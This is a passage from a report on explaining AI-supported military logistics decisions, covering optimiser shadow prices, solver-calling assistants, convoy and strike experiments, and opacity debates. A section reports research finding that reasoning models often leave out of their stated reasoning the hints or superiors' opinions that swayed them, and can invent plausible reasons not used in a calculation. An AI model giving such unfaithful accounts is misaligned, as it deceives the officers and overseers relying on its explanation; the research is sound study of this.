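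So a commander who insists on exactly 10 and 10 must care about something that the two values don't capture. Perhaps the vehicles at the base need 10 tonnes of fuel to get home, and the staff didn't enter that requirement into the optimiser. The four-point gap was correct for the problem they entered, but that problem was incomplete. Once they add the requirement, 10 and 10 becomes the best plan.

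### Whole trucks

Many supply decisions come in whole numbers, and these plans have no shadow prices. Suppose four trucks replace the aircraft, and each can carry up to 5 tonnes of ammunition or fuel, but not both. Sending all 12 tonnes of ammunition takes three trucks, one of them mostly empty, and leaves one truck for fuel, for a score of 75. Sending two trucks of each scores 80. The commander's plan is now the best because it fills all four trucks, not because of the value of fuel.

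A thirteenth tonne of ammunition would add nothing to the best score, but a fourteenth would add 5 points, so no single figure per tonne can describe the value of extra ammunition.

Some software reports a shadow price even when that price is misleading. Fellahi tested programs on a problem that assigned five tasks to three production lines at a minimum cost of 43. When asked for shadow prices, most of the programs returned an error or nothing, but one, HiGHS, returned zero. One more unit of capacity on the first line would have cut the cost by 2, but a user could easily take the zero to mean that extra capacity was worthless.

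A common workaround is to allow tasks to be split into fractions and take the prices from that easier problem. Here it gave a saving of 0.5, a quarter of the true figure. The first line had spare capacity in the original plan, but not enough for another task. Similarly, a half-empty truck may still limit a military supply plan.

Plans without whole-number limits can also have more than one valid set of shadow prices. If the depot had exactly 20 tonnes of ammunition, an extra tonne of lift would carry fuel and raise the score by 3 points, while a tonne less would leave ammunition behind and lower the score by 5. Any figure from 3 to 5 would be a valid shadow price for lift. In Fellahi's comparison, three programs reached the same best score on a small standard test problem but gave different prices. For one limit, two programs gave a price with a magnitude of about 2.27 and the third gave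 zero. An officer who saw both results might reasonably conclude that one program was broken.

For these reasons, planners do better to solve the problem again with the change they have in mind. This takes more computing time than reading off a shadow price, but it answers the question people usually ask.

### Who decided that ammunition is worth 5

All these explanations take the values of 5 and 3 as given. If the staff had valued fuel at 6, the optimiser would have sent no ammunition, and the software could have justified that plan with equally exact figures. The people who chose the values have to explain them, so a useful explanation of the plan would name those people and show how far the values can move before the plan changes. In the aircraft example, the plan stays the same as long as a tonne of ammunition is worth more than a tonne of fuel, so the staff don't need to settle whether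 ammunition is worth 5 points or 4.

They might do better to question whether every tonne should get the same score. The first tonne of ammunition is probably worth far more to a unit under fire than the twelfth. If the scores reflected this, an optimiser might choose a mixed load because it scored best, instead of loading as much as possible of whichever supply scores highest per tonne.

A badly chosen measure can do more damage than a slightly wrong value. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of the enemy body count, which the US Defense Department treated as a measure of progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to the enemy's determination to fight on. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective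 measure. The equivalent mistake in logistics might be to score a plan by the tonnes it delivers, which favours bottled water over blood plasma. An explanation that the plan delivers the most tonnes would be true, but it would not show that tonnage was the wrong measure.

Shackelford and Lilly (2026), both US Army officers with experience of supply work, argue in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* that leaders should treat optimal solutions as "starting points, not prescriptions" and must be free to depart from them. A contrastive explanation makes doing so easier to defend, because a commander who chooses 10 and 10 knows that this loses 4 points and can record why the choice is worth that loss.

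### Language models that call a solver

Few commanders will write their questions as inequalities. A language model lets them ask in ordinary English, and it will nearly always produce a fluent answer. But if a commander asks why the base is getting only 8 tonnes of fuel, the model might write a convincing paragraph about road conditions and the enemy's likely movements, even though neither was part of the calculation.

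If the assistant cites a stock report for the 12 tonnes of ammunition, an officer can open the report and check the figure and its date. But the citation doesn't show that the figure affected the plan, and an assistant can cite a genuine report for a conclusion that the report doesn't support.

An assistant that passes the question to an optimiser and reports the result is easier to check. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) works this way. For some questions, such as how sensitive the score is to a limit, the language model selects a function the developers wrote in advance. For a "why not" question, it writes code that adds the user's alternative as a constraint and solves the problem again. If someone asks for shadow prices in a whole-number problem, OptiChat tells them it can't supply any and suggests testing a specific change.

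The developers tested OptiChat on 24 optimisation problems, with 172 questions written by people trained in the field. Using OpenAI's o3, which newer reasoning models have since overtaken, it answered 89 per cent correctly. It got 94 per cent of the sensitivity questions right with its ready-made functions, but none when o3 had to write all the code itself. On questions about larger changes to the inputs, o3 did slightly better without the functions.

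The assistant was least accurate on "why not" questions, answering 78 per cent correctly with o3 and 62 per cent with GPT-4.1. Krarup and colleagues found that these are the questions people ask about plans, so users are likely to need the assistant most for them.

The type of error also matters, because users can see that a program has crashed but may not notice that it has solved the wrong problem. Logic errors, in which the code or function call was valid but didn't represent what the user had asked, made up 65 per cent of o3's mistakes. They made up 22 per cent of GPT-4.1's, because many of its mistakes were invalid code or function calls.

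Suppose the commander asks, "Why not send at least 10 tonnes of fuel?" and the assistant adds a requirement for at least 10 tonnes of ammunition instead. The original plan already meets that requirement, so the score stays at 84, and the assistant reports that the commander's alternative would not change the score. That answer is wrong by 4 points, even though the optimiser worked correctly. The assistant could guard against this by showing the requirement it added and the resulting plan. A commander who sees 12 tonnes of ammunition and 8 of fuel under the heading "your alternative" will notice the mistake.

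### Do the written reasons match the real ones?

When an assistant doesn't call a tool, the text it writes may be the only account of its reasons. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this text as faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning that produced the answer.

As with attributions, researchers have to test indirectly whether a chain of thought is faithful. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

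In a test of this kind, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. It measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so a unit can't assume that a larger model will report more accurately what influenced its answers.

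Some influences were much less likely to appear in the models' explanations. On average, the explanations mentioned 54 per cent of the hints that invited the models to agree with someone's opinion, and 36 per cent of those that appealed to consistency. This is worrying for staff work, where a request often includes a superior's view. An officer might write, "The colonel favours sending fuel first. What is the best plan?" If that remark tips the model towards fuel, its explanation may mention only consumption rates and distances, and leave out the colonel's preference.

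Young also searched the models' working and final answers separately for keywords acknowledging the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of cases in the working and about 28.6 per cent in the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because text can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Still, an officer who sees only the final answer probably gets a less complete account than one who also sees the working.

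The exact percentages call for some caution because Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models may therefore mean nothing. The questions came from academic tests, where a planted hint is easy to isolate, but supply planning has many influences at once. The models also date from early 2026 or before. The results do show that the rate varies a great deal between models, and a buyer could run the same test on the model a supplier is offering.

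Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, one sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and finds different arguments for each. A supply officer could ask whether the northern depot can deliver sooner than the southern one, then ask the reverse in a new conversation. If the assistant answers yes both times, at least one set of reasons is unreliable.

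Young cites other researchers who argue that a chain of thought may help people monitor a model even when it leaves something out. An officer who reads that a convoy will cover 400 km in four hours can see that the speed is unrealistic without knowing whether that step affected the answer. To test whether a colonel's opinion in the prompt affected the answer, the officer can delete it and ask again several times, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

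### The Marine Corps' decision engine

A US Marine Corps planner who wants to know whether a deployed unit has everything it needs must search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether Tagup's Manifest platform can collect the data and compare courses of action within hours. Tagup calls Manifest a "logistics decision engine", and users can question it through a chat interface named Argus.

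In August, Tagup announced a $2.1 million contract modification to extend the use of Manifest to some planning for the whole Pacific theatre. Smaller Marine units already use it for medical and aviation supplies. The company's chief executive, Jon Garrity, told Defense One that the platform covers more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts.

The command wants Manifest to compare courses of action by their effects on readiness, cost and operational risk. This is a contrastive explanation if planners can include their own alternative. But Manifest works differently from the optimiser in the cargo example. Tagup's *AI for Logistics Decision Advantage* describes a system that simulates millions of possible futures and uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It can rerun a scenario with one change, but the planner would also need to know how much the results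 vary by chance. If moving an engine from Okinawa to Darwin appears to raise readiness by half a percentage point, but two identical runs can differ by a whole point, the comparison explains nothing because the gain could be due to chance.

RAND compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for routing aircraft through defended airspace. The learned planner typically did worse, but it could respond better when the situation changed. RAND suggested using such planners for quick updates, which would give operators time to work out a better plan with their usual methods. A supply headquarters that lost a port could similarly use a learned planner to redirect ships already at sea and an optimiser to draw up the following week's schedule.

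The most detailed public account of Manifest covers medical supplies at Camp Pendleton, Darwin and a site in the Philippines. Mata, Zhao and Polera (2025) report in *Collaborating With Universities and Small Business Innovation Research* that Manifest cut operating costs by over 20 per cent while maintaining readiness. The same tools could have raised readiness by up to 13 per cent, but the unit chose to deal with budget cuts first. An explanation of why a site holds fewer supplies than before should therefore include that choice as well as the demand forecast.

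The published savings are hard to interpret. In 2025, Tagup reported 20 per cent lower purchasing costs and 40 per cent less materiel to manage. Its 2026 figures are 25 and 30 per cent. The two sets of figures may come from different units or periods. The company also lists a 13 per cent rise in readiness among its measured results, but Mata and colleagues, one of whom works for Tagup, had presented that rise as something the unit could achieve. All of these numbers come from the supplier and its partners.

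Defense One and Tagup explain what Argus is for, but not how it turns a question into a calculation or how often it interprets the question correctly. OptiChat's errors suggest that Marines should insist on seeing the scenario that Argus actually ran.

### Routes chosen at random

Gen. Reed of US Transportation Command wants to make supply routes harder for an enemy to predict. Lawrence reports that in his September speech, Reed called for a shift from "vulnerable, predictable routing" to randomised push logistics, and said that AI would allow the military to randomise routes. Reed didn't say how the command would choose the routes or when it would start.

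Randomising makes it harder to justify the route of any one shipment. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and the enemy can set an ambush on only one of them. The ambush would destroy an average of six trucks in the north or four in the south, where there is more cover. An optimiser that ignored the enemy's ability to learn would always choose the south. Once the enemy noticed, each convoy would lose four trucks on average.

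If the convoy goes north with probability *p*, an enemy in the north destroys 6*p* trucks on average and an enemy in the south destroys 4 × (1 − *p*). The planner's best choice makes the two equal:

6*p* = 4 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.4.

With 40 per cent of convoys going north and 60 per cent going south, the average loss is 2.4 trucks wherever the enemy waits. The planner can explain this policy easily, because any other split would give the enemy a better place to wait. The explanation would be safe to publish, since an enemy who knew the percentages couldn't use them to do more damage, but the route of the next convoy has to stay secret.

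Suppose a convoy goes north and loses six trucks. Its commander asks why it didn't take the southern road, and the only true answer is that the random draw picked the northern one. Solving the problem again with the southern road doesn't provide a better reason, because both roads have the same expected loss of 2.4 trucks on any given day against an enemy who also varies the ambushes to do the most damage.

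An investigator can still check whether the planners followed the policy if the record includes the percentages, who approved them, and the starting number, or seed, that the software used to make the draw. With the same software and seed, the investigator can repeat the draw and confirm that the result was north. The investigator can also count the routes taken by many convoys. Out of 100, about 40 should have gone north, and a count below 30 or above 50 would suggest that somebody interfered or the software was faulty.

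The interference could be well meant. A dispatcher who dislikes the northern road might draw again whenever it comes up, and accept the second result. Only 16 per cent of convoys would then go north, and an enemy who noticed could wait in the south and destroy nearly 3.4 trucks per convoy instead of 2.4. Shackelford and Lilly advise that leaders should be free to depart from the plan, but this is risky here unless the leaders have new information about the road, such as a report that a bridge is down.

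## How explanations change the decisions people make

An explanation can accurately describe a forecast or plan without helping the person who has to act on it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving two groups the same machine advice, one with an explanation and one without, and comparing their decisions. Only a few of these experiments concern logistics, and the largest military one is about approving strikes.

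The results are easy to misread because the experiments measure three different things. Trust is what people say about the system, usually in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often they follow its advice, and accuracy is how often they make the right decision. A mechanic who reads that vibration caused an alert may trust the software more and replace more of the pumps it flags, without getting better at telling failing pumps from sound ones.

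*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term appropriate reliance for the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A simple way to measure how well people tell the two apart is

discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Someone who follows every recommendation or ignores them all scores 0 points. Someone who follows all the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones scores 100.

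### Rerouting a convoy

The experiments closest to a supply decision come from the US Army Research Laboratory, which tested RoboLeader, a program that suggests convoy routes. For *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues recruited 76 students and local residents through a Florida university, and 60 completed the experiment. Each supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone through three half-hour missions while watching camera feeds for enemies. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader suggested another route, and 6 of its 18 suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from a commander's messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

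One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. Participants who saw no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong suggestions. Those who saw only the reason accepted 1.14, but those who also saw the report's age accepted 2.65.

People who were given a reason rejected hardly any more of the right suggestions than the group without reasons, so the reason did not simply make them more suspicious. They got 15.7 of the 18 decisions right, compared with 14.1 for the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

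The group that decided best gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group without reasons gave it 58.6, and the group that also saw the report's age gave it 61.6. Only the gap between the lowest and highest scores was statistically significant. If the Army had chosen between the two explanations by trust score, it would have picked the one that led people to accept more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

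Wright and colleagues think the report's age made the message ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of a bomb may or may not still be true, and participants who couldn't tell seem to have deferred to the software. This complicates the case for having recommendations show where their data came from. A supply officer who sees that a stock count is four hours old may also need to know when a count is too old to use.

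For a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the researchers put hazards on the map for both the current route and the suggested one. They also lengthened the reasons to show how much weight RoboLeader gave each hazard. This time the reasons made no significant difference. The averages for the two experiments give these approximate scores:

| What participants saw | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Discrimination |
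|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no reason | 93% | 54% | 39 points |
| Experiment 1: reason | 91% | 19% | 72 points |
| Experiment 1: reason and report age | 94% | 44% | 50 points |
| Experiment 2: no reason | 69% | 17% | 52 points |
| Experiment 2: reason | 68% | 15% | 53 points |
| Experiment 2: reason and report age | 74% | 25% | 49 points |

Even people without reasons accepted few wrong suggestions, so the fuller map seems to have provided some of the help that the reasons gave in the first experiment. But they also rejected many more of the right suggestions, and overall accuracy fell to about 13.3 out of 18. The map may not have caused this, because the decisions were also harder. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original, but in the second, participants had to weigh the hazards on both routes.

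### Logistics staff and resource planners

Pokorny tested explanations on 135 military logistics professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States. The software predicted logistics risk from national logistics scores, US defence purchasing records and data on armed conflict, and was right 83 per cent of the time. Each participant got SHAP attributions, counterfactuals or confidence intervals. Confidence intervals show how uncertain a prediction is but give no reason for it. The scenarios ranged from permissive conditions to ones contested by an enemy.

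People's trust best matched what the software deserved when they were given SHAP explanations in contested conditions and counterfactuals in permissive ones. But the scenario affected this match much more than the explanation did, accounting for 52 per cent of the variation that the experiment's other factors did not explain. By convention, 14 per cent counts as a large effect. The type of explanation mattered most for how satisfied people were with it.

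These results are a weak basis for choosing an explanation. Every participant got one of the three outputs, so the comparison can't show whether any output is better than a prediction without an explanation. Each of the nine combinations of output and scenario had only about 15 people, and the participants came from four countries. Pokorny also measured decision quality, but the study's abstract doesn't include the result. In a 12-week field study with 45 people, trust grew fastest among those who saw counterfactuals, which is an improvement only if the software deserved more trust than they first gave it.

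A defence-funded Australian team led by Tim Miller did compare explanations with no explanations, asking people to allocate resources with help from an AI planner. Those who got explanations performed better and trusted the planner more, according to the University of Melbourne's summary, *Explaining AI decisions*, which gives no participant numbers or effect sizes. By contrast, the most accurate RoboLeader group reported the least trust. The two results are compatible because more trust is appropriate for a planner that is usually right, and RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

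### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments that tested a replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice that one would have accepted from a person. Many writers on military AI worry about the opposite problem, that officers will approve whatever the software recommends.

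Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants got more detailed information, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

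The result concerns how often officers agree with a recommendation. Suppose they approve 60 per cent of strikes when a person recommends them and 50 per cent of the same strikes when software does. If more detail raises the second figure to 60, the aversion to software is gone, but the extra strikes approved could be lawful or unlawful. According to the abstract, the explanatory features encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", which is a good sign, but neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports whether officers made fewer mistakes. It is also not obvious that people should treat both sources equally, since one may be more reliable.

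People can also die when a crew rejects a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All of the public group had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, half of it wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

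When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two groups reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, so a trust questionnaire would not have predicted the difference in switching.

It isn't clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Cadets may have tried harder at a task that resembled their future work.

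Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure almost certainly overstates people's reluctance to follow AI. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so rejecting correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials would mean rejecting about nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. They counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so they seem to have counted participants who had already identified the aircraft correctly as rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

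Comparing cadets' responses to the AI and the human analyst is a better test of algorithm aversion, and the responses differed little. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice. No participant received an explanation of the advice, although some were told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

### When people can see for themselves

The Australian Army funded the experiment described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. Each of 81 trainee officers watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, which might correctly identify a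 rifle or wrongly identify a camera. Other clips had no labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. But in one series of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The trainees may also have ignored them because they could look at the object themselves. A mechanic can likewise see a crack in a bearing, but can't see one that is only forecast for next month. The experiment was also fairly small, so it may have missed a modest effect. In addition, a label such as "rifle" gives the software's conclusion without explaining how the software reached it.

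### Agreeing more without choosing better

Civilian experiments give the clearest evidence that explanations can increase agreement with both correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several kinds of data. Some participants got only its overall advice. Others also got an explanation, separate advice based on each kind of data, or both.

| | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
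|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions about the advice | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points with explanations, but discrimination hardly changed, going from 11.6 points to 12.8. People followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy improved because the AI was usually right. The percentages imply that it was right in about 75 per cent of trials, so anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have been more accurate than either group.

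With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would have done harm. Participants with the fuller display followed 9.6 per cent more of the right advice and 8.4 per cent more of the wrong. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, accuracy rises only when

9.6 × *a* > 8.4 × (1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 47 per cent.

If maintainers reacted this way to the 54 alerts in the earlier example, of which about 50 were false, they would replace about 0.4 more failing parts and 4.2 more sound ones. They would make more mistakes overall, but the change could still be worthwhile if failures were expensive enough. At $10,000 a removal, the extra replacements would cost about $46,000, but preventing 0.4 failures at $5 million each would save about $2.2 million. For the cabin heater, whose failure costs $30,000, preventing the same number of failures would save only about $13,000. Real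 maintainers would probably become more sceptical after so many false alarms, so these sums only illustrate that less accurate decisions can sometimes be more valuable.

AI advice can make people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when it comes without an explanation. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer questions, but they almost stopped doing so once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people consulted the AI less and declined somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

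A maintenance form that offers only "replace" and "dismiss" would make this worse. If an inspection finds no fault but the forecast might still be right, the best decision may be to fly the part and check it again in ten hours. The form should include that option.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the effort it takes to check an explanation. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants could see from a reason such as "potential IED" which hazard to look for in the commander's messages. If the commander had said that the hazard had cleared, they could reject the suggestion within seconds. In the second experiment, the map already showed the hazards, so the reason added less.

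*Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research that supports this account. People are less likely to over-rely on AI when checking its advice is more worthwhile. In one experiment on language models, explanations made people rely on the answers more, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. For a mechanic, the equivalent of a source might be a repair entry showing that a colleague replaced the temperature sensor last week. A paragraph on how rising temperature indicates wear gives the mechanic nothing to check, even if it is true and well written.

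Some checks also take too long. If a shift receives 20 alerts and each explanation takes ten minutes to verify, checking them all takes over three hours. Tired maintainers might then read the explanations without verifying them, which could be worse than having no explanations if fluent ones make wrong alerts more convincing. The experiments provide little evidence on this because none of them varied only the time pressure. RoboLeader paused the simulation while participants decided.

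The effect of an explanation also depends on whether people start by trusting the machine too much or too little. The Israeli officers were reluctant to act on the software's information, so more detail led them to treat it more like information from human analysts. RoboLeader users who were given no reasons accepted over half of the wrong suggestions, so they needed help rejecting them. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive would help people who wrongly reject it and harm those who wrongly accept it. An Air Force office should therefore find out which mistake its maintainers make more often before it designs the display.

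Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not reliably. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed only a wrong label, 66 per cent of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent of the lay people's. Some of those people would have been wrong without the AI, so the figures overstate its influence. When the AI gave written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, possibly because plausible reasoning in a profession's own language can persuade its members too. Experienced mechanics may be similarly misled by an explanation that sounds like a colleague's diagnosis but is based on the unstable attributions that many failure models produce.

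In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who were good at mentally rotating objects gained more from the reasons than others did. An explanation that helps on average can therefore help some users a lot and others not at all.

*Is That Clear?* notes that prompts for deliberation can reduce over-reliance on AI even though users rate them less favourably. A unit could, for example, ask mechanics to record their own diagnosis before the software shows its explanation. Mechanics might well find this annoying and rate the feature poorly in a satisfaction survey, even if it was preventing mistakes.

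### From targets to fuel pumps

Results from targeting experiments only partly apply to maintenance. Approving a strike may kill civilians, so a cautious officer tends to refuse. For a mechanic, the cautious response to an alert is usually to accept it and replace the part. The aversion that *Black Box Warfare* found could be weaker in maintenance, or limited to risky recommendations, such as leaving a gearbox in service past its usual interval. GAO reported that maintainers do hesitate over alerts, but some of that hesitation comes from workload and missing spares.

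Spares planning has a less clear default, because giving one squadron an extra valve may leave another short. The RoboLeader studies are a better guide here than the strike experiments, since RoboLeader participants also chose between two options that each had risks. But those participants were mostly young civilians with about an hour and a half of training, while supply staff may do their job for years.

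PANDA has also produced far more advice than participants saw in the experiments, with over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, compared with 18 suggestions for RoboLeader users and 10 aircraft for the cadets. In several experiments, the advice was wrong more often than C3 AI reports for PANDA's alerts. It was wrong about a sixth of the time in Pokorny's study, a third with RoboLeader and half for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. If 92 per cent of PANDA's alerts are correct, as C3 AI reports, maintainers may stop checking them, and the experiments would then underestimate how readily they accept the wrong ones.

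The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* distinguishes systems that describe the present from those that predict or plan. It argues that good data and validation can justify trust in a system that reports the current state of maintenance or supply, but help least when the output concerns the future. A stock count belongs to the first group, and a failure forecast or a movement plan to the second. Validation can help more with failure forecasts than with battle plans, however, because depots can take apart hundreds of removed pumps and find out how many were failing.

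Those inspections would also make a proper experiment possible. The Air Force could randomly assign mechanics to see either the alert alone or the alert with an explanation, then have the depot examine every flagged part, including those the mechanics had left in place, after a fixed number of flying hours. Each group would need roughly 400 false alerts to detect a drop from 54 to 44 per cent in the share that mechanics accept, and more if a few mechanics handled most of the alerts. Leaving suspect gearboxes in helicopters for research would be wrong, so the trial would have to start with parts such as cabin heaters, whose failure costs money but does not endanger anyone.

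## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

Explanations don't reliably help mechanics spot false alerts, so an air force might do better to test a model thoroughly and let people act on its alerts without explanations. If a model had caught 98 of the last 100 failing gearboxes, a maintenance office would have a strong reason to follow it, even if nobody understood how it worked. Whether that reason is enough depends on what the tests covered and which precautions the office would drop once it trusted the model.

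### The case for a proven opaque model

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex London cites both drugs to argue that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many experts expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

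London adds that human experts are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses draws on experience that nobody else can inspect, much like a crew chief who grounds a helicopter because it sounds wrong. Software is easier to test, since an engineer can run a model on 1,000 old cases in an afternoon and count its mistakes.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for aircraft parts. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a design will work. A gearbox is more like a bridge in this respect, because engineers designed it and can take it apart. His argument fits demand for spares better, since demand depends on flying plans, weather and people's ordering habits. But RAND found that an updated conventional forecast predicted demand for spares nearly as well as its AI model,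 so the Air Force may gain little by accepting an opaque model for that task.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to predict when a system will work, and that they can do this without knowing why it works. He compares them to the handlers of combat dogs. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there definitely is. An animal psychologist could explain more about dogs in general but would be worse at predicting what Buddy does next.

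Wood argues that explanations mainly help engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes. He thinks they can harm users, by persuading a unit that anyone can run the system with little training, or by becoming a formality before deployment. He cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew he describes as overconfident in their combat system. Kahn and colleagues describe the same crew as rejecting the system's correct output. Because the accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little, the case is weak evidence about explanations.

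Wood writes mostly about weapons, and his distinction between users and troubleshooters doesn't work well for maintenance, because a mechanic is both. Knowing that nine alerts in ten are right gives the mechanic a reason to act on an alert but doesn't help find the fault. The comparison with dog handlers also depends on the handler having worked with the same dog for a long time. A retrained model may keep its name but make different mistakes, and if a unit gets each new frontier model within 30 days of release, as the January 2026 memorandum requires, its staff will have little time to learn each one's mistakes.

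### Disputing a single recommendation

An officer who has to answer for a decision needs a way to dispute the advice behind it. Suppose software recommends sending the last spare engine to the northern base, and the supply officer thinks the southern base needs it more. If all the officer knows is that the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the only possible objection is that this may be one of the other 10 per cent. An officer who can see that the software is counting two northern aircraft that left yesterday can correct the mistake.

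According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, programmers write each instruction in traditional software, while a machine-learning system works out its own method from data. A commander who doubts a learned rule therefore has no author to ask about its purpose.

This is a strong argument for showing people the inputs and the alternatives, but a weaker one for explaining every step of the model. The officer in the example needed only an up-to-date list of aircraft. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the same debate in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque software that acts on its own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

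### Right for the wrong reason

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from a US medical project of the mid-1990s, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, the best neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did so 77 per cent of the time.

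Another team member's system, which produced readable rules, learned from the data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma that care.

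The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

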